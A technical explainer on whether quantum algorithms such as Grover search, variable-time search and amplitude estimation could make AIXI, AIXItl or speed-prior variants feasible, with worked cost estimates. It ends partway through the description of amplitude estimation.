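# Would quantum computers make AIXI feasible to run?

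## What AIXI computes, and which versions a computer could run at all

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and developed in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, gives short programs more weight than long ones, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under that weighted mixture. Because the mixture contains every computable world, the same definition applies to playing chess, driving a car or predicting the stock market. Nobody can run AIXI, but researchers use it to define the best behaviour for an agent with unlimited computation, and some build practical agents by approximating it.

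A quantum computer stores information in quantum states. For some problems, such as factoring large numbers, it needs far fewer steps than any known method for an ordinary ("classical") computer. AIXI demands an enormous amount of computation, so one might hope that quantum hardware would make it feasible. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (Catt and Hutter, 2020) addresses this possibility most directly. Most other relevant evidence comes from applying general results on quantum algorithms to AIXI's formula, so this section starts with the formula.

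### The formula, from the inside out

AIXI belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent acts, receives feedback and tries to collect as much reward as it can. In each cycle $k$, the agent performs an action $a_k$ from a finite set $A$ and receives a percept $e_k$ from a finite set $E$. The percept consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_k$. In tic-tac-toe, the observation would be the board, and the reward would be +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The actions and percepts so far make up the history.

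Suppose the agent plans $m$ cycles ahead, so that the last cycle it considers is $n = k + m - 1$. The number $m$ is the horizon. AIXI's action is then

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_n}\sum_{e_n}\;(r_k+\cdots+r_n)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_n)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_n}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $U$ is a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can execute any program), $q$ is a program written as a string of bits, and $\ell(q)$ is its length.

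The rightmost sum is over programs. Each program is a hypothesis about the world that takes the agent's actions as input and returns percepts as output. A program is included only if its output matches everything the agent has observed and the particular future under consideration. A program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each additional bit halves its weight.

Ray Solomonoff had proposed this weighting in 1964 for the simpler task of predicting a sequence without acting on it. His universal prior gives a string $x$ the probability

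$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) also describes $M(x)$ as the probability that the universal machine prints a string beginning with $x$ when its input consists of random coin flips. The flips produce a given program $p$ with probability $2^{-\ell(p)}$, so a short program is more likely to turn up than a long one.

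Catt and Hutter illustrate the prior with the weather. Let 0 stand for a rainy day and 1 for a sunny one, and let the record of the past week be 0101000. The probability of sun tomorrow is $M(01010001)/M(0101000)$, the total weight of the programs that print the record followed by a 1, divided by the total weight of all programs that print the record. The true sums have infinitely many terms, but suppose for illustration that only three programs print the record. A 5-bit program and a 7-bit program continue with 0, and another 7-bit program continues with 1. Their weights are 4/128, 1/128 and 1/128, so the probability of sun is 1/6. If the next day is sunny, the two programs that continued with 0 drop out, and the remaining program makes all later predictions. AIXI learns only by removing programs that don't match the record from the sum, and the weights of the other programs stay the same.

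This crude procedure predicts well. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if a computable random process $\mu$ generates the bits, the expected squared differences between $M$'s prediction and the true probability sum to at most $K(\mu)\ln 2/2$ over an infinite sequence, where $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$. If that program is 100 bits long, the bound is about 35. Because the sum is finite, the expected squared error must approach zero as the sequence continues.

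The rest of the formula is planning. For each possible future, meaning a sequence of $m$ actions and $m$ percepts, the agent multiplies the total reward by the weight of the programs that would produce it. Starting with the last cycle, it sums over the possible percepts to get an expected reward for each action, and keeps the best action. It uses that result to do the same for the cycle before, and so on back to the present. Maxima and sums alternate because the agent sees each cycle's percept before choosing its next action, so its plan can depend on what happens. This is called expectimax search. It resembles the way chess programs alternate between their own best move and the opponent's, but with a weighted average over percepts in place of the opponent's move. The leftmost symbol, arg max, picks the action with the highest value.

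AIXI's formula leaves out the division by the weight of the history that appeared in the weather example. That weight is the same for every action the agent could take now, so omitting it does not affect the choice.

### Why no machine computes the full agent

The sum over programs is infinite, but the more serious obstacle is that some programs never finish. A program that has printed the first six bits of the weather record and then run for a trillion steps without output may print the seventh at the next step, or never. Its weight belongs in the sum only if it prints that bit. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt, and deciding which programs to count would require solving much the same problem.

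A better algorithm would not get around this. If a program could compute the predictions of $M$, another program could use it to print, at each step, a bit to which $M$ assigns probability at most one half. $M$ would then assign the first $t$ bits of this sequence a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But the printing program has a fixed length, so $M$ must assign every initial stretch of the sequence at least some fixed positive probability. These two bounds contradict each other for large $t$. According to Catt and Hutter, Solomonoff later proved more generally that any predictor with an error bound like the one above must be incomputable.

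Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, extend the argument to the agent. If AIXI's policy were computable, a computable environment could simulate it, give reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and give reward 1 forever after the first deviation. AIXI would learn what follows from its own behaviour, so the reward it expects from following its policy would fall towards 0. The hypothesis that deviating brings reward 1 would keep a fixed share of the weight. Deviating would eventually have the higher value, so AIXI would deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction. This holds for every choice of universal machine.

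Incomputability comes in degrees. Some incomputable quantities are still *limit computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of estimates that converge to the right value. One can stop the program at any time and use its current estimate, but its output does not show how close that estimate is. Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the minimum for any ideal of a perfect agent, since an ideal that real machines cannot even approach could not guide practical research.

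The universal prior meets the standard. An algorithm can run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and add $2^{-\ell(p)}$ to a running total when it finds that the output of a program $p$ begins with $x$. The total never decreases, and it converges to $M(x)$. A prediction is the ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can both rise and fall, but it also converges.

AIXI also has difficulty with ties. If two actions differ in value, the estimates will eventually show which is better, but no finite amount of computation can distinguish an exact tie from a tiny difference that has yet to appear. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not limit computable for certain specially constructed universal machines, when the agent has an infinite horizon and uses the measure of value from Hutter's 2005 book. That measure counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever. Offered a reward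 of 1 in a world that then ends, or a reward of 0.01 in a world that continues without further rewards, the agent takes the 0.01. With the corrected measure, which Leike and Hutter prefer, they show that AIXI is incomputable on every universal machine and at most one level above limit computable, but they do not settle whether it is limit computable.

The tie problem disappears if the agent only has to be nearly optimal. A policy is *ε-optimal* if its value is always within ε of the best possible, and with the corrected measure an ε-optimal AIXI is limit computable for any ε above zero. The tolerance can even shrink towards zero over time. Catt and Hutter remark in passing that AIXI can be limit-computed, but the two papers by Leike and Hutter support that claim only for the ε-optimal agent. Even for this agent, a program can only produce guesses that eventually settle on the right action,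 with no general way to tell when they have settled. Leike and Hutter show that for certain universal machines, any policy within 1/9 of the optimum would solve the halting problem, so no program can compute such a policy.

AIXI is incomputable because of its mixture over all programs, which includes programs that stop producing output. If the agent knew its environment in advance, and that environment were computable and certain never to stop producing output, the planning would be computable. An algorithm could find an ε-optimal policy in finite time, though it might take longer than the age of the universe.

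### Quantum machines compute the same functions

A quantum computer uses quantum bits, or qubits. An ordinary bit is 0 or 1, but the state of a qubit is a pair of complex numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, called *amplitudes*, with $|\alpha|^2+|\beta|^2=1$. The qubit is in a *superposition* when both amplitudes are nonzero. Nobody can read the amplitudes directly. A measurement returns 0 with probability $|\alpha|^2$ or 1 with probability $|\beta|^2$, and it destroys the superposition. The state of $n$ qubits has one amplitude for each of the $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits, and a measurement returns one string.

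Amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can cancel. The Hadamard gate, a standard operation, turns a qubit in state 0 into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. Measuring the qubit then would give 0 or 1 with equal probability. Applying the gate again instead returns the qubit to 0 with certainty, because the two routes to the result 1 have amplitudes +1/2 and −1/2, which add up to zero. A coin tossed twice is still random, because probabilities are never negative. When amplitudes cancel or reinforce each other, this is called *interference*, and every quantum speedup depends on it.

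A classical computer can do all of this. It can store the $2^n$ amplitudes as ordinary numbers, to as many digits as the task requires, and update them for each operation of the quantum machine. It can then calculate the probability of every possible result from the final amplitudes and return the most likely one. For 60 qubits the list has about $10^{18}$ entries, so the simulation is too slow to be practical, but it does finish. Bernstein and Vazirani proved in 1997 that a classical computer doesn't need to store the whole list. They showed that BQP lies within PSPACE, which means that a classical computer with a polynomial amount of memory can, given enough time, solve any decision problem that a quantum computer solves in polynomial time with small error.

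So a quantum computer that could compute AIXI's action would give us a classical program for AIXI's action, and Leike and Hutter's hostile environment could contain that program, which leads to the same contradiction as before. Computer scientists distinguish the Church–Turing thesis, which says a Turing machine can compute anything that is computable at all, from an extended version, which says a classical machine with access to random numbers can do so *efficiently*. Quantum computers challenge only the extended version.

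There are two apparent exceptions in the literature. Adleman, DeMarrais and Huang showed in 1997 that quantum machines with arbitrary complex amplitudes could solve problems that no Turing machine can, including arbitrarily hard ones. Roughly, the method is to encode the answers to an unsolvable problem in the digits of an angle, build a gate that rotates by that angle, and recover the digits by repeated measurement. But somebody would have to know the digits to build the gate. A classical coin whose bias encoded the same digits would be just as powerful, since enough tosses would reveal the answers. For this reason, the standard definition of a quantum computer allows only amplitudes that an ordinary program can calculate quickly to any desired precision, and the simulation argument holds for such machines.

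The physicist T. D. Kieu went further in *Quantum adiabatic algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem*, proposing a procedure that would decide, in finite time and with finite resources, whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in non-negative integers. Kieu points out in *An anatomy of a quantum adiabatic algorithm that transcends the Turing computability* that this problem is equivalent to the halting problem, so a working device would remove the main obstacle to computing $M$. The procedure would prepare a physical system in its lowest-energy state, then slowly change the forces on it until the lowest-energy state encodes the answer. If the change is slow enough, the quantum adiabatic theorem guarantees that the system stays in its lowest-energy state throughout.

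How slow is slow enough depends on the equation, so the algorithm needs a way to recognise whether the system has really ended in its lowest state. Kieu proposed a criterion, proved it for systems with two states, and argued that it extends to systems with infinitely many, as his algorithm requires. Andrew Hodges disputed the claim in 2005, and another paper announced three counterexamples in its title. Kieu, who had earlier attributed some of the objections to "entrenched but baseless prejudice", responded in *Reply to Andrew Hodges*. An argument by extension from two states to infinitely many is weak support for overturning a limit of this kind. The outcome of the dispute also has little bearing on quantum computers as engineers understand them. Kieu's *Hypercomputability of quantum adiabatic processes* places the algorithm outside the standard model and relies on infinite-dimensional spaces,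 whereas a quantum computer has a finite number of qubits.

### Finite versions and what they cost

The remaining versions of AIXI have built-in limits, and any computer could run them given enough time. The best known is Hutter's own AIXItl, which limits programs to length $l$ and to $t$ steps each per cycle. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, claims that AIXItl is superior to any other agent within the same bounds and that its computation time is on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$.

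The programs in AIXItl are candidate agents, whereas those in AIXI's formula are candidate worlds, so AIXItl is not just the formula cut off at length $l$. Each program reads the history and outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it can obtain. A program could be selected merely because its estimate is too high, so AIXItl admits only programs that it can prove never overestimate their reward. It finds these proofs before the first cycle by going through all possible proofs up to some length. In each cycle, it runs every admitted program for $t$ steps and performs the action with the highest estimate. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter compares this with how people weigh possible reactions. He concedes that AIXItl needs more computation time than human thinking because it searches blindly for proofs and checks every program up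 to length $l$, but he does not consider its output inferior.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter notes that the ideal would be an agent that runs in time $t$, without the extra factor of $2^l$, and is at least as intelligent as every other agent that runs in time $t$. Such an agent may well not exist. A more realistic goal is a running time of $c\cdot t$ for some constant $c$, which AIXItl achieves with a $c$ of about $2^l$. This factor is constant only in that it does not grow with $t$. Ben Goertzel, in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), calls AIXItl computable in principle but "completely infeasible to implement in practice".

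A different way to make AIXI finite is to penalise slow programs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior (2002) rests on a procedure that works in phases. In phase $i$ it gives each program $p$ of at most $i$ bits a budget of $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps. In phase 10, for example, a 4-bit program runs for 64 steps and a 10-bit program for a single one. If $S_i(x)$ is the sum of $2^{-\ell(p)}$ over the programs that manage to print $x$ in phase $i$, the speed prior is

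$$S(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}2^{-i}S_i(x)$$

A program that needs twice as many steps to print $x$ first succeeds one phase later, which halves its weight. Programs that run forever without printing $x$ contribute nothing, and those that first print it in a late phase contribute very little, so one can stop after some number of phases with a known error.

Catt and Hutter use a stricter cut. For a string of $n$ bits they consider only programs of exactly $n$ bits and only the first $n^2$ phases, which takes a classical computer on the order of $n^4 2^n$ steps. They admit that this truncation comes with no guarantee of convergence to the full speed prior. Putting the speed prior in place of the universal prior in AIXI's formula gives an agent that they call AIXI-Spd. If every action and observation takes up at most $n$ bits, and $O$ is the set of observations, its classical cost is of the order

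$$(|O|\,|A|)^m\cdot(nm)^4\cdot 2^{nm}$$

The three factors correspond to the size of the tree of possible futures, the time to run one program, and the number of programs. Limiting AIXI's original formula to programs of $l$ bits and $t$ steps per cycle gives the same three factors: $2^l$ programs, $t$ steps for each, and a planning tree with $(|A||E|)^m$ leaves, one for every sequence of $m$ actions and percepts. AIXItl has no separate tree because each candidate must plan within its own $t$ steps.

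It helps to have definite numbers, and the following case will serve throughout.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Length bound $l$ | 60 bits |
| Programs, $2^l$ | $2^{60}\approx 1.15\times10^{18}$ |
| Time bound $t$ | 1,000,000 steps per cycle |
| Possible actions | 4 |
| Possible percepts | 16 |
| Horizon $m$ | 10 cycles |
| Leaves of the planning tree | $(4\cdot16)^{10}=2^{60}$ |

The count of $2^{60}$ includes the shorter programs. Under the coin-flip reading of $M$, one can run the machine on every 60-bit string and record the fraction that reproduce the history. A 50-bit program begins $2^{10}$ of these strings, one for each way of filling the last ten bits, so it gets the correct weight.

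These numbers are modest for an agent. Sixty bits is less than eight characters of text, enough to describe only very simple worlds, and ten cycles is a short plan. Even so, AIXItl would take about $1.15\times10^{24}$ steps per cycle, or about 36 million years at a billion steps a second. Evaluating the formula literally, with its explicit tree, takes even more computation, because all $2^{60}$ programs run at each of the $2^{60}$ leaves, for a total of $2^{120}$ runs. Each program returns exactly one series of percepts for each series of actions, so a programmer could instead run each program only along the $4^{10}=2^{20}$ possible action sequences and add its weight at the leaf it reaches, which still requires $2^{80}$ runs.

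### Running every program at once

Sixty qubits can hold all $2^{60}$ sixty-bit programs in superposition, and a quantum computer can operate on all of them at once, but measuring the final state gives the result of only one program.

Consider what actually happens. Let $f(p)=1$ if program $p$ reproduces the history within its time bound, and $f(p)=0$ otherwise. Quantum operations have to be reversible, so the machine keeps the program and writes the result into an extra qubit:

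$$|p\rangle|y\rangle\;\to\;|p\rangle|y\oplus f(p)\rangle$$

The angled brackets simply mark quantum states, and $\oplus$ flips the extra qubit $y$ if $f(p)=1$. One use of this operation is a *query*. The time bound matters here as well, because the machine must carry out a fixed series of operations that suits all programs in the superposition, and cannot wait for stragglers. Starting with all programs in equal superposition and the extra qubit at 0, a single query produces

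$$\frac{1}{2^{30}}\sum_{p}|p\rangle|f(p)\rangle$$

The state now contains every result, but measuring it returns only one program with its result, and the rest are lost. Each program has probability $(1/2^{30})^2=1/2^{60}$ of being the one returned, so picking a program at random and running it on a laptop would give exactly the same information. If a thousand of the $2^{60}$ programs fit the history, either method has a little under a one in $10^{15}$ chance of hitting one of them.

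Interference can sometimes extract a fact about all the results together. The textbook example is the Deutsch–Jozsa algorithm, which applies to a function guaranteed to be either 0 everywhere or 1 on exactly half of its inputs. One query, followed by a round of Hadamard gates, makes the amplitudes reinforce or cancel so that a measurement reveals which kind of function it is. For 60-bit inputs, a classical computer may need $2^{59}+1$ evaluations to determine this with certainty, although thirty random ones would leave only about a one-in-a-billion chance of error. AIXI's programs have no such guarantee, because the fraction that fit the history could be anything, and after a long history it will usually be tiny.

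Even without a guarantee of this kind, a quantum computer can provide some speedup, because quantum algorithms act on amplitudes rather than probabilities. A single program that fits has probability $2^{-60}$ but amplitude $2^{-30}$. Grover search can raise that amplitude to nearly 1 in about $2^{30}$ queries, and amplitude estimation uses the same effect to estimate what fraction of the programs fit. Each query still has to run the programs for their full million steps per cycle.

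## Searching for one good program with Grover's algorithm

The simplest part of AIXI's work that a quantum computer could speed up is a search for any program of at most $l$ bits that reproduces the history within $t$ steps. A classical computer that can only run the programs and look at their output may have to try all $2^l$ of them, whereas Grover's algorithm needs about $2^{l/2}$ queries. Lov Grover published the algorithm in 1996, and it works for any collection of items that a computer can check individually.

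### How the search works

Let $N=2^l$ be the number of programs. The computer starts with all of them in equal superposition, so each has amplitude $1/\sqrt N$. It then repeats two operations.

The first operation runs the programs, checks their output against the history, and flips the sign of the amplitude of every program whose output matches. To do this, the computer makes the query described earlier with the extra qubit in a superposition that has amplitude $1/\sqrt2$ for 0 and $-1/\sqrt2$ for 1. Flipping that qubit swaps the two amplitudes, which is the same as multiplying both by −1. A measurement at this point would still return each program with equal probability, because the sign disappears when the amplitudes are squared.

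The second operation reflects all amplitudes about their mean, replacing each amplitude $a$ by $2\bar a-a$, where $\bar a$ is the mean. A matching program's amplitude is now negative and well below the mean, so the reflection lifts it well above the mean. The other programs' amplitudes start slightly above the mean and end slightly below it.

With four programs and one match, one round is enough. Each amplitude starts at 1/2, and the sign flip turns the match's amplitude into −1/2, which makes the mean 1/4. Reflecting the amplitudes about this mean takes the other three to 0 and the match's to 1, so a measurement always returns the match.

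With more programs, each round at first adds about $2/\sqrt N$ to the amplitude of a single match, so the number of rounds grows with $\sqrt N$. Boyer, Brassard and colleagues (1996), in *Tight bounds on quantum searching*, worked out the exact probability of success. If $s$ programs match and $\theta$ is the angle with $\sin^2\theta=s/N$, the probability of measuring a match after $j$ rounds is

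$$\sin^2\big((2j+1)\theta\big)$$

This comes very close to 1 after about $\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{N/s}$ rounds. For 60-bit programs and one match, that is about 840 million rounds. If a thousand programs match, 27 million rounds are enough.

Because of the sine, the probability falls again if the computer runs too many rounds. With about a million items ($2^{20}$), 804 rounds find a single match almost with certainty, but if there are four matches, the same 804 rounds succeed less than one time in a million. This matters for AIXI because nobody knows in advance how many programs fit the history. To handle an unknown number of matches, Boyer and colleagues choose the number of rounds at random below some limit, measure, and check the resulting program. If it fails, the computer raises the limit by a fifth and tries again. On average this takes at most about $\frac94\sqrt{N/s}$ rounds, less than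 four times as many as when $s$ is known. If the computer hasn't found a match after a time proportional to $\sqrt N$, it stops, with a small chance of having missed one.

Short programs are easier to find. If a 40-bit program fits, all $2^{20}$ of the 60-bit strings that begin with it count as matches, so the search takes on the order of $2^{20}$ rounds rather than $2^{30}$. The number of rounds therefore depends on the length of the shortest programs that fit, even if the length bound is much higher.

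It also depends on how long the history is. In the running example, a percept takes one of 16 values, or 4 bits, so the percepts of 15 cycles fill 60 bits. Before then, many programs may fit by listing the percepts, and finding one is quick but helps little in predicting future percepts. Later, a program can fit only if it captures some regularity in the history.

### What one query costs

Quantum operations have to be reversible, but ordinary programs are not. For example, when a program computes the AND of two bits and gets 0, the input could have been any of three pairs. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, showed that any Turing machine can be made reversible at every step. The standard method records each step on an extra "history tape" so the machine can run backward.

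Grover search also requires the computer to erase this record. If programs leave different contents in the working memory, their amplitudes can no longer cancel or reinforce each other, and the reflection fails. The computer therefore runs the programs forwards, flips the signs of the matching programs' amplitudes, and runs the programs backwards. Each round takes two runs, as Boyer and colleagues point out.

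Suppose for now that a million steps are enough for the whole history. The search for a single 60-bit match then takes about $1.7\times10^{15}$ steps. At the billion steps a second assumed earlier for a classical computer, that would take about 20 days, compared with up to 36 million years for the classical search. Quantum hardware is much slower per step, so this comparison shows only the time saved by the algorithm.

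The history tape needs room for a million records, which means at least a million extra qubits. Bennett published a method that needs less memory in 1989. *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation*, by Buhrman, Tromp and Vitányi, describes it as a game with pebbles, each standing for a stored snapshot of the computation. The machine computes up to the midpoint and stores a snapshot, continues to the end and stores the result, then reruns the first half to erase the midpoint snapshot. This takes three half-length runs instead of two, and the machine can divide each half in the same way.

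Halving the million steps ten times gives 1,024 segments of about a thousand steps. The machine has to process $3^{10}=59{,}049$ segments, so the computation takes about 58 times as long, and the 20 days become about three years. But it needs only about a dozen snapshots and a history tape of a thousand records, which saves a lot of memory if a program uses 1,000 bits. If the halving continues as far as possible, the method needs time of order $S\,T^{1.58}$ and memory of order $S\log T$ for a computation of $T$ steps that uses $S$ bits. Buhrman and colleagues also describe a method by Lange, McKenzie and Tapp that needs hardly any extra memory, but its running time is exponential. *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* concludes that the main limitation of Bennett's later method is memory rather than time, since the simple history tape can always be used instead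 if there is room for it.

### Waiting for the slowest program

A classical computer can abandon a program as soon as it prints a wrong percept, but basic quantum search has to run every program for as long as the slowest one. *Improved Algorithm and Lower Bound for Variable Time Quantum Search* (2023) notes that this is wasteful when most items take much less time than the maximum.

Andris Ambainis addressed the problem in *Quantum search with variable times*, and the generalised technique is called variable-time amplitude amplification. It divides the computation into stages. *Quantum linear system algorithm with optimal queries to initial state preparation* (2024) explains that after each stage, the algorithm amplifies the part of the superposition that could still succeed and suppresses the part that has already failed. Programs that print a wrong percept early therefore lose most of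 their amplitude before the long stages begin.

The saving is smaller than one might expect. If program $p$ takes $t_p$ steps, a bound in *Near-Optimal Separations of Certificate Complexity from Randomized and Quantum Query Complexity* (2026) puts the expected cost of finding one of $s$ matches at the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_p t_p^2}{s}}\,\Big(1+\ln\frac{N}{s}\Big)$$

The root mean square running time determines the quantum cost, and it gives slow programs more weight than the average does. Suppose 99% of programs fail after a thousand steps and 1% run for the full million. The average time is about 11,000 steps, so stopping each program when it fails makes a classical search 91 times faster. The root mean square is about 100,000 steps, so the quantum search becomes only 10 times faster. The logarithmic factor, about 43 for a single 60-bit match, could cancel that gain.

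For AIXI, the slow programs would mostly be those that stop printing without ever making a mistake. Their share of all programs, $q$, depends on the universal machine. Variable-time search can reduce the time by at most a factor of $1/\sqrt q$.

### Comparison with Levin search

Classical search can also do better than trying every program for a million steps. In 1973 Leonid Levin proposed a search that runs each $\ell$-bit program for $2^{i-\ell}$ steps in phase $i$, the same schedule that Schmidhuber later used for the speed prior. If no program is the beginning of another, phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps. If an $\ell$-bit program reproduces the history in $t_p$ steps, the search finds it after roughly $2^{\ell+1}t_p$ steps in total, without needing a length or time limit set in advance.

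Levin search can beat a straightforward use of Grover search. Suppose the target program has 20 bits and needs a thousand steps. Levin search finds it within about 2.1 billion steps. Grover search over 60-bit strings with a limit of a million steps takes up to 2,300 rounds on average, or 4.6 billion steps, because it runs every program a thousand times longer than necessary. Grover search is faster for a 30-bit program with the same running time, needing about 150 billion steps compared with up to 2.2 trillion for Levin search.

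One can combine the two ideas by running Grover search with a low time limit, then raising the limit and the number of rounds in phases. The cost is about $2^{\ell/2}t_p$, times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the total. The square root applies to the number of programs and does not reduce the time that a single program needs.

### Choosing the best policy in AIXItl

AIXItl also searches through programs, but its candidates are policies that estimate their own reward. In each cycle, it must find the admitted candidate with the highest estimate. That estimate isn't known in advance, so there is no fixed test for a match.

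Dürr and Høyer (1996), in *A quantum algorithm for finding the minimum*, solve this problem with a moving threshold. Adapted to finding a maximum, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a candidate at random and use its estimate as the threshold.
2. Use Grover search, in the version for an unknown number of matches, to find a candidate with a higher estimate.
3. Make that estimate the new threshold and repeat until the time runs out.

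The threshold rises quickly because each search returns a random candidate from those above it, which on average skips half of them. Dürr and Høyer show that the $r$-th best candidate becomes the threshold with probability only $1/r$. The last few searches take most of the time because very few candidates remain above the threshold. With a limit of $22.5\sqrt N+1.4(\log_2N)^2$ steps, counting a Grover round as one step, the algorithm finds the best candidate with probability at least 1/2. Ten repetitions reduce the chance of failure below one in a thousand.

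*Quantum algorithms for optimizers* (2024) presents Grover's algorithm with a circuit that computes each value when it is needed, so the candidates' estimates do not have to be stored in a table. For AIXItl, this circuit would run a candidate for $t$ steps and compare its estimate with the threshold. The search would take on the order of $t\cdot2^{l/2}$ steps, while the classical agent takes $t\cdot2^l$. In the running example, $22.5\cdot2^{30}$ rounds with two runs of the circuit each come to about $4.8\times10^{16}$ steps, or a year and a half per cycle at a billion steps a second. This is 24 million times fewer steps than the classical agent takes, but still far too slow to be useful.

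If the agent has to act sooner, it can use the best candidate found so far. Since no admitted candidate overestimates its reward, the agent still knows a lower bound on its choice's expected reward under AIXI's mixture.

### The proofs and the list of candidates

The estimate $t\cdot2^{l/2}$ excludes the time spent finding proofs that candidates are valid, meaning they never overestimate their reward. According to *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the initial search through all possible proofs of $l_P$ bits takes time of order $l_P^2\cdot2^{l_P}$. A proof has to state which program it is about, so $l_P$ is normally much larger than $l$. Hutter acknowledges that this one-time search takes far longer than running the agent for any reasonable number of cycles.

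Grover's algorithm can speed up the search for a single proof, but AIXItl needs all the valid candidates. Boyer and colleagues mention that crossing off each match once it is found makes it possible to find all $s$ matches among $N$ items in time of order $\sqrt{sN}$, though this requires an enormous amount of memory. With proofs of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters) and up to $2^{60}$ valid candidates, this would reduce $2^{1000}$ checks to about $2^{530}$.

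The agent would then have to store the list in a form that the quantum computer can read in superposition. Even one bit per 60-bit string, to mark whether the candidate is valid, takes 144 petabytes. Writing a list of up to $2^l$ entries also takes up to $2^l$ steps, so the square-root saving applies only to the cycles that follow.

Alternatively, the computer could recompute the proofs by searching over proof strings instead of programs. Each query would check the proof, run the program it concerns and compare the estimate. This requires no list, but every cycle takes about $2^{l_P/2}$ rounds. If the proofs are more than twice as long as the programs, that is more than the $2^l$ runs the classical agent needs per cycle once it has its list. For 60-bit programs, the two counts are equal when the proofs are 120 bits, or 15 characters, long.

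Hutter mentions a variant that suits a quantum computer better. Each candidate must justify its estimate anew in every cycle, for instance by constructing a proof for the current history, and if it can't, its estimate counts as zero. A query could then run any string of $l$ bits and check the proof it produces. This agent needs neither the initial proof search nor the list, and its running time is about $t\cdot2^{l/2}$, plus the time for checking proofs. However, candidates must find their proofs within their $t$ steps, so the agent would overlook a policy that acts well but takes too long to justify its estimate.

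In all of these versions, the quantum computer also has to repeat work that the classical one can avoid. The classical AIXItl keeps each candidate's working memory and continues from there in the next cycle. Measurement destroys the quantum computer's superposition, so in cycle $k$ it has to run the candidates again from the beginning, which takes up to $kt$ steps. Saving their working memories individually would take $2^l$ steps. After a thousand cycles, the advantage in the running example has fallen from a factor of 24 million to about 24,000. This comparison assumes that the classical computer has room for $2^{60}$ working memories. If it doesn't, it also has to start again each cycle, and the quantum computer keeps its full advantage.

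### What a square root is worth, and what one program leaves out

A classical computer that can perform $2^{60}$ program runs can search all programs of up to 60 bits. With the same number of runs, a quantum computer can search programs of up to about 120 bits, or slightly fewer after constant factors. Provably, no quantum algorithm can do substantially better using queries alone. Going from 8 characters of program text to 15 lets the search include programs for more interesting environments, but if the shortest adequate description of an environment has 1,000 bits, Grover search still needs about $2^{500}$ rounds.

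AIXI's predictions depend on all the programs that fit the record, so even a successful search for one of them is not enough. In the earlier weather example, the three programs that fit account for six matches when written out as 7-bit strings, and only one of the six predicts sun. Grover's algorithm returns each match with equal probability, so it returns that one a sixth of the time. This equals the probability of sun under the weighted mixture, but a single search produces only one program with a definite forecast.

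Acting on that forecast could go badly wrong. Suppose programs with 99% of the weight predict that an action will earn a reward of 1, and the rest predict a reward of −1,000. The expected reward is about −9, so AIXI would avoid the action if doing nothing earned 0. An agent that searched for one program and acted on its forecast would take the action 99 times out of 100.

AIXItl still faces this problem, even though its search only has to find the highest estimate. A valid estimate must not exceed the expected reward under AIXI's full mixture, so each candidate has to take the other possible worlds into account within its own time limit.

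An agent could also repeat the Grover search and count how often each forecast comes up. With a hundred searches, it could estimate the probability of sun with a typical error of about 0.04, and halving the error would take four times as many searches.

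## Summing over all programs with amplitude estimation

An agent that makes predictions by repeating Grover's search needs a hundred times as many searches to make them ten times as accurate. Amplitude estimation, a quantum algorithm for estimating probabilities, gets the same improvement with ten times the work. It can also estimate what fraction of all programs fit the agent's history.

### How amplitude estimation works

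If a quantum computer runs all 60-bit programs in superposition, a measurement has some probability $p$ of returning a program that matches the history. The universal prior $M$ can be read as the probability that a program chosen by coin flips produces the history, so $p$ is the value of $M$ for that history, counting only programs within the length and time limits.

If a random program matches with probability $p$, a classical computer needs about $1/p$ random attempts to find a match. Amplitude amplification, the generalisation of Grover's algorithm, takes about $1/\sqrt p$ rounds. The survey *Quantum algorithms* (2023) describes it as a way to raise the success probability of a quantum subroutine by repeatedly calling the subroutine and a test of whether it has succeeded. *Quantum Amplitude Amplification and Estimation* (2000), by Brassard, Høyer and colleagues, explains that, as in Grover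 search, each round at first adds a roughly constant amount to the amplitude of a match, which here starts at $\sqrt p$. The subroutine does not have to choose programs uniformly. If a heuristic proposes a matching program once in a million attempts, amplification finds a match in about a thousand rounds.

The same rounds can also reveal $p$. As in Grover search, the probability of measuring a match after $j$ rounds is $\sin^2((2j+1)\theta)$, where $\sin^2\theta=p$. It rises and falls more slowly when $p$ is small. Amplitude estimation measures the frequency of the oscillation in four steps:

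1. Put a counter into an equal superposition of the numbers from 0 to $M-1$. (Here $M$ is a number of rounds, not the universal prior.)
2. In the part of the superposition where the counter holds $j$, apply $j$ rounds of amplification to the programs.
3. Apply an inverse quantum Fourier transform to the counter. This operation, which also appears in Peter Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring, turns a steady oscillation into a peak at its frequency.
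4. Measure the counter. If it reads $y$, the estimate of $\theta$ is $\pi y/M$, and the estimate of $p$ is $\sin^2(\pi y/M)$.

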